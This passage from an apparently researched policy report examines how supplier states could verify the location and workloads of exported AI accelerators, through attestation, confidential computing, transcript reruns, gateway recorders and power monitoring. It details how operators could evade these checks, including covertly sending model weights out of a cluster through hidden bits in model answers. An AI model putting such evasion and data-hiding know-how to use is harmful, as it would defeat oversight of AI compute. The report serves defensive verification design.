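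Power data can reveal large discrepancies. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 50,000 of them draw about 35 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. An electricity bill showing half that load would suggest that many of the chips were idle or absent. But removing 500 chips would lower the load by only 0.35 megawatts, which normal variation could easily hide. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If Malaysia shares those figures, the supplier state could compare them with its own export records.

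### Nvidia's location software

When Nvidia's software was first reported in late 2025, it was an optional update for customers. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the software would estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with servers run by Nvidia. The product, Fleet Intelligence, has been generally available since May 2026.

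On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that buy AI chips and rent out their computing power) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia says the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It also says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is only about twice the number in the hypothetical cluster.

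It is unclear how well the software would detect a dishonest operator. Nvidia's technical introduction describes a program that the customer installs on each machine to collect data without changing settings. Customers can see their chips grouped by the location where they enrolled them, but the introduction doesn't describe a delay measurement. Daily integrity checks use signed reports that only the two newest generations of chips support. H100s are older, so a cluster of them would be visible in the inventory without such reports.

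TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how audits will check location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing. Nvidia could presumably stop selling to a neocloud that refused, but the chips already in its data centre would keep working.

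### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The Senate then added a companion version to its annual defence bill. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include the measure in the final defence package. The next day, the final text was still unpublished and Congress had not yet voted on it. The package will probably pass, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century.

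The Chip Security Act would instruct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad. The House committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department up to a year after the Act becomes law. If the final text keeps that deadline, the requirement might not apply until the end of 2027. It would cover chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a country, so chips already installed abroad might not be covered until they were re-exported or transferred.

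The mechanism could be something other than a delay check. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: facility inspections, company attestations, and location signals from the chips. These would produce very different evidence. Attestations, for example, would give the department another signed statement from the companies it was trying to check.

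Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the inspections only have to be "periodic", so operators who know the schedule can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. She is right that this is a weakness, although the department could still require random visits.

BIS does not appear to have a general tracking requirement of its own, though individual licences may contain one.

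### Objections from China and the industry

In summer 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. The quoted statement gave no technical evidence, and Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors.

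The accusation combines location checks with remote shutdown, but a chip can answer a landmark server without letting the server switch it off. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that Nvidia couldn't use its fleet software to disable smuggled chips. Nvidia has also published the code of the program that customers install, so a host state can check what the program collects. But the host state can't use that code to check the rest of the chip, and publishing it is unlikely to reassure a government that already distrusts American hardware.

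The Chip Security Act may not be read as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. A chip maker could still add one voluntarily or under another law. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, quotes this text in *The Chip Security Act* but overstates it by arguing that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches.

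The industry's main public objection has been that tracking may not be feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Nvidia's 30 November announcement, however, suggests that the company considers at least some form of location check workable.

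A second concern is that buyers will lose trust in American chips and look elsewhere. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether embedded controls would preserve global trust in US technology. The CAIS Action Fund replies that without location tracking, BIS must choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and more exports with large-scale smuggling. If BIS could see where chips were, it could approve more sales. This argument may hold for a European neocloud with nothing to hide from Washington, but it is less convincing for a host state that sees the tracking itself as the threat.

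### Testing the methods on Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, split off from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023 and then bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. It installed chips in Malaysia and Indonesia, apparently to serve Chinese customers remotely. This account comes from a 2025 New York Times investigation, which *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا* summarises in Arabic.

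A BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia in September 2024 because the size of the company's purchases had raised suspicions. Three people familiar with the inspections told the Times that American officials were worried to find Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes, because Megaspeed could have shipped it elsewhere after the visit. The officials also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence.

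The suspicion remained unresolved for the next two years. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* says that in June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers made an on-site check and questioned Megaspeed's chief executive. In December 2025 Nvidia, which was not a neutral judge because it had sold the chips, said an internal review had found no evidence of diversion.

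In November 2026 the US government confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays another New York Times claim, that a Malaysian subsidiary received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia has argued that it had permission from the Commerce Department. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that Malaysia's trade ministry is checking whether the subsidiary re-exported any chips, and that the ministry says it never gave the company the permit required to do so. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has found that it diverted chips.

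The table shows what each method could have added to the visit in September 2024.

| Method | What it could have added | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Which chips should have been at the site | Where they went after the visit |
| Seals and cameras | Signs that somebody had opened or removed the boxes | Chips that had left earlier |
| Video walkthrough | Another look at the boxes a week later | A staged scene |
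| Delay check | Proof that the running chips were not in China | Chips in boxes, which can't reply |
| Power data | A load too small for the number of chips bought | A few hundred missing chips |

The delay check would have failed on the equipment that worried the officials. A register combined with seals would have been more useful, because inspectors could have confirmed on a second visit whether the same chips were still there. Once the chips were installed and running, regular delay checks could have shown whether they remained in the region, which might have settled much of the dispute over re-export.

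They would not have identified the customers. *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, from UA.News, cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was Megaspeed's largest customer and had lent it money through subsidiaries. If Alibaba used chips in Malaysia over the internet, every chip could have replied from its declared location. Investigators would have needed contracts, payments and access records to find out who was using the chips.

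In the hypothetical cluster, signed replies from all 50,000 chips could show that they were in the right region, and a visit to check them against a register could confirm that they were in the declared building. Together, these checks would verify the chips' location for as long as they continued, provided that nobody had extracted the keys. They would support completeness only by ruling out undeclared work on chips that had left the site. The replies would be the same whichever run the chips were working on and whoever had ordered it, so they would provide no evidence about the run's identity, user or purpose, or about the custody of the weights.

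## What the chips themselves can attest

The key that lets a chip answer a location check can also sign a report about the software the chip has loaded. A supplier state could use these reports to learn something about a training run without sending anyone into the building, though the operator would have to set up the machines to produce the reports and pass them on.

### From a fixed key to a signed report

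Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how attestation works on Nvidia's H100, partly by intercepting messages between the chip and its software. Slightly simplified, there are five steps:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns the chip's unique secret key into it, so that nobody can change it afterwards, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
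2. When the chip starts, it checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. It also measures the firmware by computing a hash, a short string that changes if any part of the input changes.
3. The chip combines its fixed secret with the firmware measurements to derive another key, which it uses to sign reports.
4. A verifier, meaning a program that checks the evidence, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip returns a signed report that contains this number and a set of 64 measurement records.
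5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates, asks Nvidia's servers whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the measurements with the values Nvidia has approved.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing a report from before it changed the software.

The startup check in step 2 is called secure boot. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) points out in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite, whereas attestation and delay checks fail if someone extracts the chip's private key.

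In its latest format, the verified attestation report contains 31 items for each GPU, according to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*. Most of them record whether a certificate, signature or reference file passed a check. The others include the chip's model and unique identifier, its driver and firmware versions, and whether secure boot and debugging are switched on. None of the items covers the program, the data or the user.

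To learn about the program, the verifier also needs a report from the server's main processor, the CPU, which runs the tenant's software and sends work to the GPUs. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes CPU reports that cover the startup software and the hardware and firmware configuration. Engineers can extend the measurements to the application. On servers that combine Intel CPUs with Nvidia GPUs, the CPU and GPU reports can go to separate verification services, one run by Intel and the other by Nvidia.

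### What protected execution hides from the operator

Current data-centre accelerators have a protected mode, which Nvidia calls Confidential Computing, that can hide a tenant's work from the operator. It works with a similar mode on the CPU, which runs the tenant's software in a virtual machine (a software-defined computer) isolated from the rest of the server.

The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys the operator never has. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that on Nvidia's B200 the hardware also encrypts data on the link between CPU and GPU and on the links between GPUs. The GPU releases the keys for a session only after the attestation checks pass. The operator can still run the job, but can't read or alter the code, the training data or the weights while the machines use them.

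The H100 offers less protection. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it leaves its own memory and the direct links between GPUs unencrypted, so secure traffic between GPUs must go through the host computer. A frontier training run depends on fast links, so protected mode would probably be impractical for the hypothetical run if the 50,000 accelerators were H100s. Blackwell chips, including the B200, encrypt both the memory and the links.

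The operator still has its billing data and power readings, and Asad and Grunseid found that protected mode doesn't increase power use. Gu and colleagues found that the contents of commands sent to the H100 were encrypted, but much of the information accompanying them was readable.

In protected mode, Nvidia's tools can't trace individual GPU operations, because the traces could leak protected data. An auditor who had planned to rely on the operator's detailed monitoring would need evidence from inside the protected environment instead.

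The mode also slows training. Asad and Grunseid found that training on eight B200s lost 10 to 13% of its speed, compared with about 1 to 3% for well-configured use of a finished model. At that rate, the hypothetical 90-day run would take about 100 to 103 days. But they tested only one server and didn't measure the effect on traffic between servers, and the hypothetical run would need 6,250 servers of that size.

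Nvidia's newer Rubin generation protects a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as one unit, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*. The hypothetical cluster would fill about 700 of these racks. But an Nvidia talk in the programme of CC Summit (2026) still listed attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and network switches "as a unified trusted system" among the challenges.

### A valid report about a training job

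Suppose that the tenant of the hypothetical run agrees to use protected mode and wants to prove what it trained. The following procedure is only an illustration, built from features that exist separately:

1. Before the run, the tenant commits to its training data by giving the auditor a hash of the whole dataset. If anyone later changes a document, the hash will no longer match.
2. The auditor reads the training program and records its hash. The program rejects any data that don't match the commitment.
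3. The servers load the program into protected virtual machines. The CPU reports include the program's hash, and the GPU reports cover the firmware and driver.
4. A separate server holds the key that decrypts the training data and releases it only if both kinds of report pass. Nvidia's *Attestation* describes this kind of conditional release for encrypted models and software.
5. Each virtual machine creates a temporary key and includes the public half in its report. The auditor can then tell that later messages come from the attested software, a technique that *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes for confidential testing of AI models.
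6. When training ends, the program signs a statement that links the hashes of the code, the data and the finished weights.

If all the checks pass and the hardware is sound, the auditor learns that this program ran on these chips, read the committed data and produced these weights. This is much better evidence of what was run than an operator's log. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the data or the weights, but someone it trusts must read the code.

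An auditor can't tell from a hash whether the data are submarine recordings or cookery books. To check that models and data have agreed properties, Baker and colleagues suggest running tests on confidential data inside a protected environment and releasing only a short result, such as pass or fail. These tests could help find sonar recordings without exposing the rest of the dataset, but a general-purpose dataset would pass whether the customer was a bank or an army.

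The signed statement also doesn't identify who ordered the run. A shell company could rent the chips, submit an approved program and receive a valid statement. The program could encrypt the finished weights so that only one named company could open them, which would give the auditor some evidence of who holds them. But that company could then decrypt the weights and pass them on.

Each report covers only the chip that produced it. If 40,000 accelerators produced valid reports and another 10,000 produced none, those 10,000 could do about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. The operator could also restart a chip that had passed, run another job on it overnight with different software, and return it to the approved program in the morning. To rule this out, the auditor would need either fresh reports at unpredictable times or a record in the chip of every restart.

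The guarantee also depends on every layer of software inside the protected environment. *Double Blind Evals* notes that a vulnerability in any one layer can, in principle, undermine the whole environment. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protected execution and hardware trust. Chipmakers can fix some flaws with new firmware, and a verifier can reject chips that still run the old version. Flaws in the silicon usually last as long as the chip.

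### Proposals for attesting more of the workload

Researchers have proposed several ways to prove more with the hardware. These would help mainly with completeness and the identity of the run, and some could also help control where the weights go.

The most direct proposal is for chips to sign records of their work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests having chips report properties such as the amount of computing, the hours of operation, the data and the training technique, and prove which other chips they are connected to. An auditor could then check that a declared run used all 50,000 accelerators, without seeing the tenant's code.

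Baker and colleagues outline how this could work. The tenant declares whether a job is training and where in memory the weights and data will be. Permanent system software on the machines compares this declaration with what happens during the job and signs a certificate. The chips also keep a secure count of their certificates, so the operator can't delete one unnoticed. If the certificates also record chip-hours, the auditor can add up the hours and look for missing work.

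An operator could try to avoid this by mixing in machines without the software, so the chips would have to check that every other chip in the cluster was following the same procedure. It is also hard to recognise weights or data that a tenant has disguised, and Baker and colleagues treat this as an open technical problem.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would move the checking to a separate "guarantee processor" housed with each AI chip in a secure enclosure. This processor would encrypt and authenticate the data going to and from the chip and keep verifiable records of the chip's activity. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the device would erase its secrets if somebody broke into the enclosure, permanently blowing fuses if necessary. Stronger versions could also stop the chip from running work that breaks agreed rules.

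*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) warns that someone who wanted to extract a powerful model might need to compromise only a single device. This is a serious weakness for custody of the weights, because a thief needs only one complete copy of the model, whereas cheating on the size of a training run would require thousands of compromised chips.

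A tamper-evident enclosure, the simpler kind, extends the idea of a seal to the whole case around a server, and inspectors examine a random sample. A tamper-responding enclosure also erases keys or disables the equipment when it detects an intrusion. Both kinds are meant to make signed reports more believable by showing that nobody has altered the hardware that produced them, but neither measures what the chips compute.

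| Proposal | Stage of development | Changes to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Signed workload records | Limited version released as open source; a complete version is still a design on paper | Possibly only new firmware and drivers, if the chip's security features are strong enough; otherwise new chips |
| FlexHEGs | Still a proposed architecture in 2026, though some possible components exist | A guarantee processor and a secure enclosure for each AI chip; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
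| Tamper-evident enclosures | Commercial tamper protection exists; suitable versions for AI servers still need development | New server cases; the chips can stay the same |

The condition in the first row may be expensive to meet. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are robust enough, and estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing the 50,000 chips in the hypothetical cluster would cost $1.5 billion, even if the old chips still worked.

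Tamper-evident enclosures would cost less but, like seals, would be useless if the host state kept inspectors out. A device that erases its own keys when it detects tampering avoids this problem, because the next attestation request fails. But an operator could blame a broken sensor, and someone would still have to investigate.

### Why each side distrusts the device

The chips are in the host state's territory, often run by an operator that the supplier state suspects. The company that designed them, wrote their firmware and installed their keys is in the supplier state. If the two governments distrust each other, each has good reason to doubt a chip's signed report.

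The main problem for the supplier state is that the chips are in someone else's physical possession. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers broke protections on recent Intel and AMD processors, which also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, according to SecurityWeek. Intel (2025) responded that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of its protections. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same position and said it did not plan to provide mitigations.

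This is a defensible choice for a commercial product. A bank that rents computing power mainly needs protection from malicious software and curious administrators, and a cloud company caught attacking its own servers would lose customers. A host state hiding a military training run would have different incentives, months alone with the equipment, and possibly the help of a government laboratory. The makers don't claim that their products protect against such an attacker, so a supplier state shouldn't assume that the products do.

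According to Gu and colleagues, the threat model for Nvidia's design includes an operator who controls the host computer, intercepts traffic to the GPU or removes the GPU from the server. But it excludes sophisticated attacks that open the chip's package. Such attacks are difficult and may destroy the chip, but a state that has 50,000 chips could sacrifice a few.

The host state worries about the chips' maker, Nvidia, which publishes the approved measurements and runs the services that check GPU reports and revoke certificates. Nvidia could in principle approve firmware with a hidden function, or revoke the certificates of genuine chips so that they fail the checks. The US government might pressure it to do either. Gu and colleagues don't report finding a hidden function in the H100.

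Researchers found the H100's protected mode hard to check because most of it is closed, either inside the chip or in software that Nvidia distributes without source code. When they scanned 16 megabytes of the chip's control addresses in protected mode, 1,042 fields still returned values. Nvidia had not documented what most of the control registers do, and the researchers asked the company to explain the exposed fields. A suspicious host state would probably want an explanation too, and might not believe Nvidia's answer.

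A host can reduce its dependence on Nvidia by running the verification software itself, which lets it confirm that a report is valid without having to trust the supplier state. But it would still compare the report with values from Nvidia, using certificates that lead back to Nvidia.

The supplier state trusts Nvidia more than the host does, so it mainly needs protection against tampering in the data centre. The host mainly needs assurance that verification won't be used for espionage or sabotage. It accepted some of that risk when it installed American chips, but it might reasonably refuse to add a device that can also disable them.

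Aarne and Petrie propose that rival governments could build flexHEGs they trust by examining an existing design together, developing a new one jointly, or using duplicate components. With duplicate components, each side would supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed, so a backdoor in one processor would not be enough to falsify a report. The sides might also nest two enclosures, one made by each side.

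Duplicate processors would cost more, and Aarne and Petrie give the example of overhead rising from 5% to 10%. Duplicate processors would also let either government lock the chip by making its own processor disagree. A joint design avoids this, but the two governments would have to cooperate for several years, and they may not agree even on a one-day visit.

Even if a chip's design is trusted, the chip could be sabotaged during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000 in detail, including physical imaging of the chip. If someone had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 50 sabotaged devices it would be about 5%, and with one it would be 0.1%. Random testing could therefore uncover a plan to falsify the records of a large run, which would require sabotaging many devices, but it would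 probably miss the single device needed to copy the weights.

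## Recording and recomputing what the data centre ran

A supplier state that doubts the accelerators' own reports can check the work by having some of it recomputed. The operator declares what it ran, and a recorder outside the operator's control collects evidence while the machines are running. Later, a verifier picks parts of the declared work, runs them again on machines it trusts, and compares the results.

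This approach comes from a larger scheme by Baker and colleagues, who propose six largely independent layers of verification for uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. A full version of any one layer could in principle be enough to verify compliance.

| Layer | What it would contribute | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Logs of the chips' activity | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
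| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips, to compare with the declaration | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors | An estimate of total computing, for example from power use | Analysis probably needs separate trusted machines |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
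| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Third parties can hardly check it |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the first three layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. Recording and recomputing belong mainly to the second and third layers. Engineers could add some versions of these layers to existing data centres without replacing the chips.

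### The training transcript

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out how a verifier could check a large training run without repeating all of it. The operator keeps a training transcript with three parts: the settings, including the number that fixes every random choice; the training data, in the order of use; and snapshots of the weights from along the way, also called checkpoints. The settings and data almost completely determine the final weights. The check, which Shavit adapted from earlier work, goes roughly as follows:

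1. The operator commits to the data and snapshots by handing over their hashes.
2. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random. Otherwise the tenant might have started from a model that it had trained secretly.
3. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring snapshots.
4. For each pair, it loads the earlier snapshot and trains on the declared data for the declared number of steps.
5. It compares the resulting weights with the later snapshot.

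Rerunning all of the training would take as much compute as the original run, and even a perfect match would not be conclusive. Shavit warns that an operator might construct a false transcript that leads to the same final weights. This is harder if the operator must commit to its snapshots early, before it knows which ones the verifier will pick.

Someone also has to link the transcript to the chips in the building. Scher and Thiergart describe a method, which they estimated was one to five years away, in which each chip occasionally logs a hash of its memory, which holds part of the model's weights. This method would make verification depend partly on the chips again.

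The amount of computation the reruns require depends on how often the tenant saves a snapshot. Hourly snapshots would divide the hypothetical 90-day run into 2,160 segments. If 1% of the segments are false, the verifier must rerun about 280 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. That is 13% of the run, and a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 19 months to rerun it at the same speed per chip.

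Shorter segments greatly reduce the amount of recomputation. With a snapshot every minute, there are 129,600 segments, and the verifier needs about 300 reruns, which the same 1,000 chips could finish in ten or eleven days. But a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each, so the snapshots would fill about 260,000 terabytes. At €500 for a 28-terabyte disk, the storage would cost about €4.6 million. Restarting a run also requires other data that the training software keeps, which could multiply the storage cost several times, though the total would still be small compared with the price of 50,000 accelerators.

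The reruns are a random sample, so they can easily miss a brief deviation. If the tenant trained on forbidden data in only five of the one-minute segments, 300 reruns would have about a 1% chance of including one of them.

### When honest reruns differ

Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. If a machine keeps only four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001. Accelerators working in parallel may add the same numbers in different orders, and the small differences can grow over many training steps.

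A verifier therefore can't demand identical weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) accepts a segment if the error is small compared with how far the weights moved:

distance between rerun and declared snapshot ÷ distance the weights moved in the segment < tolerance

Dividing the distance by the movement matters late in training, when the weights change slowly. If the check only set a fixed limit on the distance, an operator could then pass by submitting the same snapshot twice without training in between.

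The tolerance for each method must also be loose enough for honest operators to pass, but strict enough to catch slight changes to the data. Tests that use less compute can be run on every segment to reduce the reliance on reruns. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing whether the model at a given checkpoint has memorised the data it most recently trained on. If the model shows no sign of having memorised the declared data, the transcript is suspect.

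*SciCheck* (2026) addresses the harder problem that two valid runs of the same procedure end with different weights if they start from different random weights. Its scheme requires a blueprint of the data, model design and settings before training starts, then combines reruns of short segments with a test of whether the snapshots look like those of a genuine run. For the hypothetical run, the problem matters only if the tenant withholds the starting weights or the random choices, which a complete transcript includes.

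Better software could remove some of the differences. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, finished models can already give bit-for-bit identical answers if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. DeepSeek published software in 2026 that achieves this at scale, supposedly with little loss of speed. Training across 50,000 chips is harder to reproduce on a cluster of 1,000, because the smaller cluster would have to add up results in the same order as the larger one.

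### Recording everything that enters and leaves

A perfect transcript of the declared run wouldn't rule out a second, undeclared run on the same machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes making such a run useless by preventing its results from leaving the cluster unnoticed. It builds on several earlier ideas, including the "digital perimeters" that Harack and colleagues at Oxford proposed in 2025 for committing to a cluster's traffic.

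The proposed recorder, a "Secure Gateway Device", sits between the cluster and the outside world, at a point where the data centre has already decrypted incoming traffic. It handles an outgoing packet of data in five steps:

1. A component called an active warden overwrites the parts of the packet's header that the sender could choose freely, such as certain port numbers. Otherwise the operator could spell out a message through its choices.
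2. The replacement values come from random numbers supplied by both sides. Each side commits to its number before it learns the other's, so neither controls the result.
3. The warden holds the packets briefly and sends them on a fixed schedule, to stop the operator from hiding a message in the gaps between them.
4. A processor computes a hash over the contents of one or more packets and sends it to the verifier.
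5. An optical splitter, a passive part that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of that signal. The operator can then confirm that the verifier receives only hashes.

The operator stores the full data. If the verifier later picks a hash, the operator must produce the matching data, and a separate facility repeats the computation. With 3,200 random challenges, the verifier has a 96% chance of detecting an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records, however much traffic there is.

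Neither side has to trust a processor the other supplies, because each can watch the signals going in and out. This avoids much of the difficulty with joint hardware designs, though both must still trust the physical security of the building and the cables.

The storage looks affordable. For 100,000 chips serving customers at full capacity, the design would produce at most 200 petabytes of hashes a year, and the operator would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of data. The disks for the data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. These figures assume very wasteful storage, so the real cost should be lower.

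The device's speed is less certain because nobody has built it. A simulation written in Python handled about 39 megabits per second, and the 100,000 chips would send out roughly 8,000 times as much. The case that a real device could keep up rests on earlier wardens, which have processed 100 gigabits per second, and on the paper's calculation that a common programmable chip could hash about 410 gigabits per second with 13% of its capacity. The warden would delay packets by 10 to 100 milliseconds, which most chatbot users would hardly notice.

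The design assumes that the data centre serves customers, whereas the hypothetical cluster spends 90 days training. The recorder's job is easier during training because little data should leave the cluster and a copy of the weights would be conspicuous. The danger is greater afterwards, when the cluster starts serving customers and the operator can hide information in the model's answers.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that, even with checks on those answers, an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, 50,000 chips could secretly send out 10 megabits per second. At that rate, a model the size of the one behind ChatBIT, about 26 gigabytes, could be sent out in under six hours, and the trillion-parameter model in about 18 days. This is a worst case, in which the operator controls all the answers and the chips are always busy, but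 it shows that the recorder can't yet secure the weights.

The proposal leaves several other tasks to someone else:

- finding other ways out of the building, such as radio signals or signals sent through the power lines;
- detecting undeclared work whose results stay inside, or are short enough to slip out;
- limiting what the operator can secretly send into the cluster;
- reproducing the computation exactly in the verification facility;
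- deciding whether a declared workload complies with the rules.

### Accounting for the remaining computing power

Verifiers can use compute accounting to check for undeclared work that might remain inside the data centre. They estimate how much work the chips could have done, subtract the declared work, and try to explain the rest. The hypothetical cluster has 108 million chip-hours in 90 days, but three sources of error make it hard to estimate how many were available for a second run.

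The first is hardware failure. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At this rate, the hypothetical run would have about 2,100 interruptions, nearly one an hour. If each stopped the whole cluster for five minutes, the run would lose about 9 million chip-hours. An operator that needed five minutes per interruption but claimed ten would have another 9 million chip-hours for undeclared work, about a twelfth of the run's total.

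Utilisation is a larger source of error. If the tenant declares 40% but can reach 50%, it can finish the declared run in 72 days and use the whole cluster for undeclared work in the other 18, which is enough for another 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation as an open problem. Rerunning segments on 1,000 chips helps only partly, because utilisation on a small cluster doesn't show how fast the large one could have run.

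Finally, the operator may say that chips were idle when they were busy. A power meter could reveal this, since arithmetic uses energy, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show how imprecise the evidence is. They write the total energy as:

energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

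The meter measures only total energy, and the operator can influence each of the quantities that add up to it. In tests on Nvidia's A100, an older accelerator, the energy per operation in a 16-bit number format varied by a factor of two, partly because multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying other numbers. With no declared work running, the chip drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending partly on what it had just been doing. An operator could therefore reduce the energy its declared work uses and use the difference for hidden work.

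The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues take the smaller of the energy limit and the time limit and express it as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format.

| What the verifier can do | Hidden work it can't exclude, as a share of full capacity | The same share of the hypothetical cluster's capacity |
|---|---|---|
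| Read a power meter, with hidden work in 8-bit numbers | Up to 1.16 | 4.5 × 10^26 operations |
| Read a power meter, with hidden work in 16-bit numbers | Up to 0.66 | 2.6 × 10^26 operations |
| Read the meter, rerun the declared work and impose the tightest restrictions | Up to 0.059 | 2.3 × 10^25 operations |

The first share exceeds one because the A100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. The last column assumes that the cluster's chips behave like A100s, which nobody has tested. The shares are upper limits that a real operator might not reach, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid a share of at least 0.41. On the hypothetical cluster, this would be 1.6 × 10^26 operations, as many as in the declared run.

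A power meter alone is of little use for compute accounting. Rerunning the declared work makes it more useful by showing how much energy that work should have needed. Comparing that figure with the meter reading assumes that the declared work took place, which reruns can confirm but a meter can't. How much unexplained computing a supplier state should tolerate is a separate question.

### Recognising training from its electrical signature

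A verifier can try to recognise the type of computing rather than estimate the amount. Training cycles through calculating, exchanging results and updating the weights, which produces a pattern in the power draw that answering customers' questions doesn't.

Several experiments have tested whether a program can spot the pattern. Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own readings of power, temperature, memory use and data traffic (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around a GPU's power cables (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a meter on a whole facility's power supply (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026).

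| Experiment | Tested on | Without disguise | Against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy over the whole collection, which included some disguised runs | 43–87% of training detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% detected in five minutes, at least 87% over a day |

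The first method works without new sensors, and it detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several GPUs, partly because traffic between GPUs is hard to hide. But the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could falsify them. An external probe avoids this problem but requires access to the machines. A facility meter needs much less access, and reading it twice a second is enough. However, a large battery between the meter and the chips could smooth out the pattern.

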